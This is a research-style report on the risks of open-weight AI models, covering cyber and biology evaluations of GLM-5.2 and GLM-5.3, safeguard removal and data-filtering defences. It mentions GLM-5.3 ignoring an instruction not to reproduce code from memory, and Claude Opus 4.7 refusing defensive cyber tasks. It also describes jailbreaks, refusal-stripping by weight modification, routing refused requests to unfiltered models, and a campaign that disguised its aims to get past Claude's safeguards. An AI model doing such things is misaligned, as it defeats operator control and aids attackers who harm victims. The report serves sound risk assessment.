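All these machine sizes assume 4-bit weights, so they are useful only if models can be quantised without serious damage. Nvidia's tests of Nemotron suggest they can. The company published 21 scores each for the 16-bit and 4-bit versions, counting the four parts of one customer-service test separately. The 4-bit version did worse on 12 and better on nine.

| Test | What it measures | 16 bits | 4 bits |
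|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Completing tasks through a command line | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure information on the web | 44.4 | 41.4 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| RULER 1M | Using very long texts | 94.7 | 94.0 |

Rounding off a model's weights is unlikely to make it better at science, so a rise like the one on GPQA is probably chance, and some of the small falls may be too. The losses on coding and web searches look more real because the changes there are larger and mostly downward. The biggest fall on any test marked out of 100 was still only 3.4 points, in the banking part of the customer-service test. The rounded weights take up roughly a quarter of the memory of the 16-bit weights, which would not fit on eight H100s.

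Nemotron is a favourable case, however. Nvidia used 4-bit arithmetic for most of the model from the start of training, so the model had already adapted to low precision. A model trained entirely at 16 bits could lose more when compressed afterwards, and compressing a model below 4 bits to fit a smaller card would probably cause further losses. The test results also come from Nvidia, which sells the chips on which the 4-bit format runs best.

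### How long the hardware barrier lasts

The models that fit on one graphics card keep improving. Epoch AI estimated that the best models running on a single RTX 5090 could match the best models of any kind, open or closed, from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the lag at a year or less.

One pair of models in Epoch's data shows that the lag can be short but depends on the test. A version of Qwen3 30B-A3B that Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. OpenAI's o1, a closed model released in December 2024, had scored 52, so the small model caught up in just under eight months. On GPQA, however, the Qwen3 model still trailed o1, 71 to 75.

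Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Its comparison also covers models only up to August 2025. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that open models in general were four months behind the best closed ones. The lag for a single card may have shortened too, but not necessarily, because the newest open models have grown much larger while the card still has 32 GB.

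If the pattern continues, capabilities that at first require a server will reach gaming computers about a year later. Mistral Large 4 itself will still be too large for a gaming card next year, but a smaller model with similar capabilities might fit. The delay can still matter a great deal. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, for example, defenders could use that year to fix many of them before everyone with a gaming computer can look for them.

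### Renting a machine or using a host

Until then, people who want to run the largest open models but don't own a server have to use someone else's. What they rent determines how much control the hardware's owner has over them.

A customer can rent a bare server and install everything on it. Because the customer chooses the model, filters and sandbox, the server is for most purposes user-controlled hardware, even though it is in another company's building. The host knows who pays, which network addresses the server contacts and how heavily its chips are used, and it can shut the server down. In principle it could also inspect the server's memory and disks, unless the customer uses hardware that keeps them encrypted, but a host that routinely read its customers' data would soon lose those customers. So the host can normally tell that someone is running a large model, but it doesn't see what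 they ask the model.

With a managed service, the customer chooses or supplies a model and the host runs it. Cisco Talos names Baseten, Together AI, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry as platforms where customers can bring their own model without the host adding refusals. This applies to capacity reserved for one customer, which Talos says is often scarce. Customers who fall back on shared clusters may encounter filters again and worry about who else can see their data. The same company may therefore filter one product but not another. Talos does not say which hosts filter their shared clusters, and as a security company it is advising defenders who want fewer refusals, not surveying the hosts' rules. A host without a filter can still forbid certain uses in its contract and close the accounts of customers who break the terms.

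The simplest option is to pay for a model by the token. Doubleword and Fireworks AI both sell access to Nemotron 3 Ultra this way. Doubleword's *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B* lists a price of $0.50 per million tokens sent to the model and $2.50 per million it generates, or half as much for customers willing to wait up to a day. At the full rate, the $2,500 that Epoch gave as the upper price of a gaming card would buy a billion generated tokens from a model too large for that card. Fireworks AI's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra NVFP4* offers the same 4-bit version that Nvidia publishes for download.

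A host of this kind normally receives every prompt in readable form, so it can monitor use much as the provider of a closed model can. How much it monitors depends on its own policy and any law that applies to it. The model's developer has no part in that decision unless the licence gives it one.

Under Mistral's licence, companies may use, modify and sell products built on Large 4, but a company that wants to sell access to the model itself needs a separate agreement with Mistral, according to menow.fr. This lets Mistral influence which hosts offer its largest model, and it could in theory make filters or identity checks a condition of the agreement. The restriction looks mainly commercial, since it keeps rivals from competing with Mistral's own service. It doesn't cover a company that runs the model on a rented server for its own use.

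Hosts can therefore limit the misuse of very large open models in a way that neither OpenShell nor a chip in someone else's server can, by turning away a customer who has no practical way to run the model without a host. But the customer can still switch hosts, and the well-resourced groups that worry Tse and colleagues can buy their own server.

A host's filter is also less effective when the customer can run another model on a graphics card at home. Talos suggests that security teams use a hosted model for most of their work and automatically send any request it refuses to a smaller model they control. Someone with malicious intentions could do the same. They could use the host's large model for the parts of a project that look harmless and a model like Qwen on their own machine for the rest, as long as the smaller model was good enough for those parts.

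## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two strong open-weight models from China

Splitting a project between a filtered host and a private model works only if the private model is good enough at the parts the host refuses. Much of the 2026 evidence on this concerns two models from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI. It released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June and of GLM-5.3 in August. US government testers rated each in turn the most capable open-weight model yet at attacking software.

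Many people already use models like these. Hall cites a Mozilla report finding that seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter's figures cover only use through hosts, and nobody can measure how much people use downloaded copies.

### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or weapons. It used Z.ai's public interface, so the model ran on a service that Z.ai controls. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, puts GLM-5.2 a few months behind two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, in both subjects. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7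 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it.

That makes the comparison incomplete, because a model that refuses a task gets no score for skill. SaferAI's cybersecurity results are therefore more informative about the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 than about the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7. Frequent refusals are also only partly a success, because people who defend networks do many of the same tasks in their jobs.

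If Z.ai's hosted service answers a request despite any filters Z.ai has switched on, a downloaded copy running without filters will almost certainly answer it too. SaferAI's count of zero refusals therefore probably holds for downloaded copies. If the service had refused every request, we would have learned much less about those copies, because the refusals might have come from a filter that downloaders don't receive.

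Capability scores are a less reliable guide to what other users will get. Someone who runs a heavily quantised copy may get somewhat worse results than SaferAI did, and someone who fine-tunes the model for attacks may get better ones. A short test also cannot show whether Z.ai would close the account of a customer who asked for help with attacks every day. People who host the model themselves face no such check, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warned in its July assessment of GLM-5.2 that they can get around the model's safeguards.

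SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said of the results, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A slightly weaker model that helps anyone may be more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses to help attackers. But closed models refuse attackers less reliably than the Opus result suggests. The Next Web also reports on tests by FAR.AI, a nonprofit, of Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI. The testers discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals across many subjects. Unlike Z.ai, xAI and Google can patch every copy of their models.

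Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, although it had worked with Concordia AI on the general risk management framework for open-weight models. It did not answer TechCrunch's questions.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3, and published the weights only after a delay. On 14 August it warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

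A month later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw in software to make the software do something its makers did not intend. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse".

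The tests took place in isolated environments, not on live systems. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the main results. The ExploitBench benchmark uses flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

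An attacker with a 12 per cent success rate can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one working exploit in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that fails once on a particular flaw is likely to fail on it again.

On Anthropic's Binary Exploitation benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none of them. Four successes are too few to estimate GLM-5.3's success rate precisely, but they suggest that it can do something GLM-5.2 could not.

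Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model directly. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. This took the model about a day and required less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The researchers reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and it combined them into a working exploit. It ran for eight hours, needed 20 minutes of human attention and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

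They then tested how easily the model could be made to help with harmful requests. GLM-5.3 refused a direct malicious request, but it engaged 64 per cent of the time after one simple change to the request and 92 per cent after another. A copy whose weights the researchers had altered to weaken its refusals engaged every time. On two of three benchmarks of harmful requests, the alteration cut the refusal rate from above 90 per cent to about 3 and 2 per cent, and it left the model's general scientific ability broadly unchanged. Other developers had published their own altered versions within days of the launch.

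These results involve two different weaknesses. The first two changes do not modify the weights, so a host with good filters might still catch the requests. The altered copy is a problem only because the weights are public. The original model's refusals hardly matter for a downloader who knows such copies exist.

### How well the findings hold up

Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells access to closed models. Ahmed (2026) raises this in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, along with the company's interest in a stock market listing. GLM-5.3 competes with Anthropic's products on price. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index cost $0.68 per task with GLM-5.3 and $2.34 with Claude Opus 5. Customers who come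 to see the cheaper model as dangerous may stay with the more expensive one.

But others reached similar results on capability. CAISI, which published its assessment twelve days before Anthropic did, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. CAISI is part of the US government, which has its own reasons to worry about Chinese models, but Z.ai had said much the same about its own model in August.

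A later test also supports the finding on safeguards. Irregular, an AI security research firm, gave GLM-5.3 simulated multi-stage attacks that required it to enter a network, move between machines and retrieve data. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

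Anthropic's comparison with Claude is harder to accept. The researchers report that the same attacks did not succeed against "safeguarded Claude models", but Anthropic can add filters and monitoring to the service that runs those models, and outsiders cannot alter Claude's weights. The comparison is therefore between a model with every external protection its provider can add and a model with few or none. It fairly describes what an attacker would face in each case, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic is better at training refusals into weights. The phrase "without meaningful safeguards" is also too dismissive of a model that refused more than 90 per cent of harmful requests on two benchmarks before anyone altered it.

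Ahmed also notes that GLM-5.3 needs more computing power than most people's own machines have. That is true of the full model, but an attacker could rent a server or use the smaller Flash version. He argues too that nobody should find the result surprising. Anthropic would presumably agree, since it had predicted that other models would catch up with Mythos, but the risk is real even if it was foreseeable.

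The largest difference between these tests and an actual attack is that Anthropic's researchers knew which leads were worth following and could recognise a working exploit. Twenty minutes of their attention may achieve more than a week of a beginner's. There was also no security team trying to stop them. The results are good evidence that GLM-5.3 saves experts time, but weaker evidence that it lets beginners do what experts can.

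Irregular found that, in tests on open-source code, GLM-5.3 relied partly on code it had reconstructed from memory in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs the researchers examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The test's rules allowed this, but it is unclear whether the model discovered the flaws or reproduced them from its training data. The difference may not matter to an attacker who wants to exploit a known flaw, but it is another reason for caution about scores, especially as evidence that the model can find new flaws.

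In a separate evaluation, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). This matters to operators who want to keep an agent under control, because a sandbox would not detect an agent copying something from its own weights.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that defenders with access to the best closed systems can use such an interval to act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Several organisations have tried to measure the interval.

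| Who measured | Open models | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General capability | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tasks | About 4 months |

CAISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 come from the release dates of the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. AISI used the same kind of matching on two sets of cyber tests. GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 on the set of narrow tasks and like Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the other. AISI's range of 4 to 7 months therefore reflects a longer lag on the second set,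 not uncertainty about a single number. AISI's earlier measurements had put the gap at 6 to 10 months.

Irregular's results suggest that multi-stage attacks are among the tasks where open models trail closed ones most. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a separate assessment and another closed model completed 12 of 12. The tests were not identical, so these scores can't be used to estimate the lag in months, but the difference is too large for the choice of scenarios alone to explain.

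Benchmarks that developers can see in advance tend to make the gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI tested it on software problems CAISI had written itself, so the answers could not have been in the training data, and found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out, against 63 for Claude Opus 5. A reader who saw only that index might have concluded that open-weight models had nearly caught up.

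The estimated lag also depends on which closed models are included. CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was four months behind came from a comparison that, as Kumari points out, included US models open only to vetted users. The lag behind publicly available models was shorter. For someone who could not pass the vetting and whose task public closed models refuse, an open model may already have been the best one available.

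Finally, the lag grows whenever a closed developer releases a better model and shrinks when an open model catches up. Between the two GLM releases, for instance, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which outperformed GLM-5.2 in CAISI's cyber tests. GLM-5.3 then took the lead among open models, and GPT-6 Astra advanced the closed frontier again in September. Four months is a reasonable summary of the lag in 2026, but defenders who plan around it should expect less time for some kinds of attack.

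### What an open model adds to the risk

A short lag means that attackers soon get strong models without safeguards, but it doesn't show how much more harm they will do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, in six steps. An analyst first identifies who might do what harm, then assesses how serious that threat already is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse than existing tools, including closed models and web search, already do. The last two steps are to assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk and to identify the assumptions the analysis depends on. Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to published research and found that the research was insufficient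 to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

The tests of GLM-5.3 fill part of that gap. On Binary Exploitation, they include a baseline, GLM-5.2, which was already public and solved none of the tasks. They don't compare GLM-5.3 with the tools criminals use today, and some criminals can buy a working exploit. They also provide little evidence about defence. Fasano and colleagues accept that the same capabilities help people who secure their own systems. Papadatos doubts that attackers and defenders gain equally. He told TechCrunch that a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week the way a ransomware gang can.

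An invented example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose closed models' safeguards stop a share *b* of harmful attempts. Of the people they stop, a share *s* turn to an open model, which gives them what they wanted with probability *r*. The attempts that succeed after all are *b* × *s* × *r*, and so the safeguards really prevent

share prevented = b(1 − sr)

If *b* is 0.95, *s* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.8, the closed safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts but prevent only 0.95 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8), or about 49 per cent. If *r* is instead 0.3, because the open model is weaker or refuses more often, they prevent about 78 per cent.

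The two results can also represent the situation before and after a release. If older open models already served 30 per cent of the people who turned to them and a new one serves 80 per cent, the marginal effect of the release is to lower the share prevented by about 29 percentage points. Many of the attempts that succeed through an open model would have succeeded with the older ones, so the new model is not responsible for all of them. If five successive releases each raised *r* by 0.1, each would lower the share prevented by less than 6 points, and a developer could truthfully call its own contribution modest, but together the releases would produce the whole fall from 78 to 49 per cent.

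With these invented numbers, raising *b* from 0.95 to 0.99 while *r* stays at 0.8 increases the share prevented only from 49 to 51 per cent. Lowering *r* to 0.7 while *b* stays at 0.95 increases it to 55 per cent. A government would therefore reduce harm more through modest progress on open models than through near-perfect safeguards on closed ones.

None of these values is known, and they surely vary with the user and the task. For writing a fraudulent letter, *r* must be close to 1, because small open models write well. It is lower for attacks with many stages, judging by Irregular's three scenarios out of 13. Anthropic's figure of 64 to 100 per cent is how often GLM-5.3 engaged with a request, not how often it succeeded, so it is only an upper limit on *r* for those requests. As for *s*, a bored teenager may give up after a refusal, but a professional group will try the next model. If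 *s* were 1 and *r* were 0.8, closed safeguards would prevent only 19 per cent of attempts.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had this second kind of user in mind when he told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere. He is probably right about determined groups. But the formula suggests that safeguards still help with everyone else, because they stop the least determined users, who don't bother to get around them.

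The formula ignores people who go straight to an open model and never encounter a closed model's safeguards. It also counts every attempt equally, although one attack on a hospital may do more damage than a thousand clumsy frauds, and it does not account for attacks that defenders prevent by using open models.

### Evidence of actual harm

Some people are using open models to hurt others, but laboratory tests can't show this and there is little public evidence of it. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malicious software called LameHug, which used an open-weight Qwen model to generate commands that it then ran on infected computers. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. LameHug reached the model through a service on Hugging Face, so a host could have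 cut off its access. The attackers did not run the model themselves, which is the use of open weights that worries people most, perhaps because running a large model on a victim's computer would have been slow and conspicuous.

A month later, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The ransomware used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a model small enough to run on a good home computer. PromptLock turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. It was evidence that the method worked, but no criminal had used it.

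One of the best-documented AI-enabled attacks in this period used a closed model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. It succeeded in a few cases. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by disguising what they were doing. Anthropic noticed the campaign, closed the attackers' accounts and warned the victims.

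We know about the Claude campaign only because Anthropic could watch it, so these cases don't show that closed models are more dangerous than open ones. A group that did the same with a downloaded model on its own server would leave no record with any provider. Investigators might find traces on the victims' machines, but they often couldn't tell from these which model wrote an exploit, or whether a model wrote it at all. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that misuse of open models is rare. It isn't evidence that misuse is common either, and people who believe it is should be able to point to an unexplained rise in successful attacks.

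Interest in misuse extends beyond hacking. Anthropic's threat intelligence team has reported cases in surveillance and conventional weapons development. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes simulated intelligence and weapons tasks on which open-weight models typically did better than Sonnet, the company's mid-sized model, and worse than Mythos-class models. Anthropic considers that level of ability concerning in many cases. These are again tests of ability, run by a company that sells competing models.

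Biology is the field where a test score is furthest from a real outcome, because a person has to do the work by hand in a laboratory. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of practical biology tasks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main outcome was completion of the core sequence of tasks, which about 5 per cent of the AI group and about 7 per cent of the internet-only group achieved. The difference was not statistically significant.

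Those percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could have detected a large effect of AI but would probably have missed a moderate one. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The models of mid-2025 probably did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks, but they may have helped a little.

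The trial is a useful check on SaferAI's findings, because it shows that a model can answer difficult biology questions and refuse none of them, as GLM-5.2 did, without making a beginner much more dangerous. But GLM-5.2, which anyone can now download, is stronger than the models the participants used. CAISI put its general capabilities level with those of a leading closed model from December 2025, about half a year newer than the models in the trial. Nobody has published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

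## Safeguards trained into the weights of open models

A safeguard in the weights is part of every copy of a model, so it works on any machine that runs the model, whereas a filter on Z.ai's servers has no effect on a copy of GLM-5.3 running elsewhere. The most common safeguard of this kind is training a model to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have removed trained refusals from every leading open model for which they have published such a test. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model.

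Refusals still stop people who use a model without modifying it, but they are not enough against more determined users. A developer worried about those users can assess how dangerous the model would be without its refusals, and publish the weights only if that risk is acceptable. Or it can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so that less depends on the refusals.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

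In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger one fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 GB. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could get past the models' refusals or train them to do harm, and that OpenAI could not intervene afterwards. So before the release, OpenAI made and tested its own harmful versions of the larger model.

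Developers of other open models tended to report how often their model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the released version, but an attacker can modify the model. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

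One of OpenAI's modified versions refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. OpenAI also made one version as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. It thought a modified model might reach the High level of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in these two fields. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices enough help to create a known biological threat.

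OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached High. Much of the evidence was a comparison with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below that level. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In automated tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies the risks of biotechnology, the modified model did about as well as o3 on average. SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual testing, placed it below o3 in reliability and depth.

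The extra training in hacking helped very little. On professional-level puzzles the modified model came within three points of o3, but no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Removing refusals did not help because the original model never refused these tests. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, which are not problems specific to hacking.

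OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would make open models in general more dangerous. On SecureBio's automated tests, the modified version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open model in the comparison. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing, and OpenAI found both competitive with its modified model in biology. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small amount of risk.

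The comparison was uneven because OpenAI had not modified the other companies' models and, in its own tests, ran them without the web browser that gpt-oss could use. These differences probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. But the conclusion depended partly on timing, because the two newer models were not available a few weeks earlier. Wallace and colleagues accept that developers must also consider a model's absolute risk, because small increases can add up.

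### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory protocols and built a new test from protocols that were not available online. It declined to repeat all its measurements with a more elaborate set-up around the model because it expected little benefit.

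In its own account, METR (2025) counted eight of its 17 recommendations as adopted, while OpenAI counted nine. METR considered one urgent request only partly met. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. This is a serious gap because outsiders can examine the scores but, without the thresholds, can't check whether they justify the conclusion that the model is below High.

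The review was also narrow by design. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review did not cover extensive retraining by a company with more resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the improved weights for others to build on. Dangerous skills could realistically spread this way without anyone intending it.

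METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says the approval process did not change its conclusions, although it removed a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper because OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

Even with these limits, OpenAI went further than other developers of the time. Casper and colleagues, whose survey focuses on 2025 releases, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of hostile modification before release. The 2026 releases described earlier offer little sign that such tests became routine. Z.ai used its two-week delay of GLM-5.3 to strengthen its controls, but the published measurements of an altered copy came from Anthropic, after the release. Mistral could learn from its preview of Large 4 how people used the model, but not what a modified copy could do.

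OpenAI's reassuring 2025 results on hacking are also out of date, since GLM-5.3 completed some of Irregular's simulated network attacks a year later. The scenarios were different, but a developer would be wrong to rely on the 2025 results for a 2026 model.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

OpenAI also tried to limit how much biology gpt-oss learned by filtering hazardous biology out of the training text and roughly halving the amount of data it used from several biology datasets. To test whether the halving made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had received the full amount. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well in biology.

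A more thorough filter can have a much larger effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary training text and others on the same text without the documents their filter had caught.

The filter has two stages. In the first, the researchers used a language model to collect technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological threats. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms and passed the more than 90 per cent that contained fewer than two. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples checked the remaining documents for hazardous content, so that a document that merely mentioned a pathogen could be kept. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the main model.

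O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the main phase of training, they discarded every document the word search caught, about 8.4 per cent of the total. They used the classifier in only one version of the final phase, where it reduced the share removed from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous. The original test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent. So the researchers removed questions that other models could guess, and also made a version that never shows the model the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

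The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Further training on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid the safeguards added after training. The difference matters to ordinary companies that adapt a model to their own data.

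The difference probably arises because safety training tends to change when a model uses its knowledge without removing that knowledge. A little more training can reverse the change. Tse and colleagues argue that filtering lasts longer because a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. The user can still teach the model that capability, but this takes more data and work.

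### When the missing facts are in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. An agent that can search the web might find such a passage by itself.

The researchers note that if a search tool can find the passage, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model may add little. This seems right for a single fact but is less convincing for a project that requires finding, understanding and combining material from many papers, which is where an untrained person would most want help. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model ignorant of a subject may also be worse at searching for it, as human beginners are, but they knew of no direct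 test of this in large models.

O'Brien and colleagues had some success with a second safeguard, circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of chosen topics. Models with this safeguard often failed to answer questions on those topics even when the prompt included the relevant passage. Filtering and circuit breaking together held up better across the tests than either did alone. But both safeguards, whether used alone or together, failed when the model was trained further and then questioned with the passage in the prompt.

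The researchers also tried to teach models false information about biological threats, expecting this to make the real knowledge harder to learn. Instead, it often improved the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents familiarised them with the subject's vocabulary.

The experiment used only small models that could not hold a normal conversation and were weaker than other open models of their size. It shows that filtering can work, but a model like GLM-5.3 is far larger and can use tools.

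### What later experiments found

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) extended the work to models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. These models help scientists predict the effects of mutations, and developers usually publish their weights. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters.

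Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good at predicting others, and this gap grew with model size. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, filtered models improved 36 per cent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99 per cent as much for other proteins. Most of the decline was in one viral family, the retroviruses, while predictions for some other families hardly changed.

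Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost at most about $80 in computing and made it slightly worse at non-viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that the filter is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest resources and the right data.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the effect of filtering training data last longer. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of their training text. At regular intervals during training, they also adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers the model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

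With the largest model, of about 1 billion parameters, filtering alone raised the requirement to 0.10 million tokens. Adding suppression raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times as much. For the smallest model the gain was only threefold, so the method may become more useful as models grow. However, 2.09 million tokens is about one ten-thousandth of the amount used in the model's original training. Suppression also lost some of its advantage on medical exam questions, where a finer filter that removes individual words did about as well by the end of the further training.

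| Study | Material removed | Largest model | Resistance to further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text related to biological threats | 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 305 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion parameters | $47 to $79 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter only | Medical text | 1 billion parameters | 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter and suppression | Medical text | 1 billion parameters | 2.09 million tokens |

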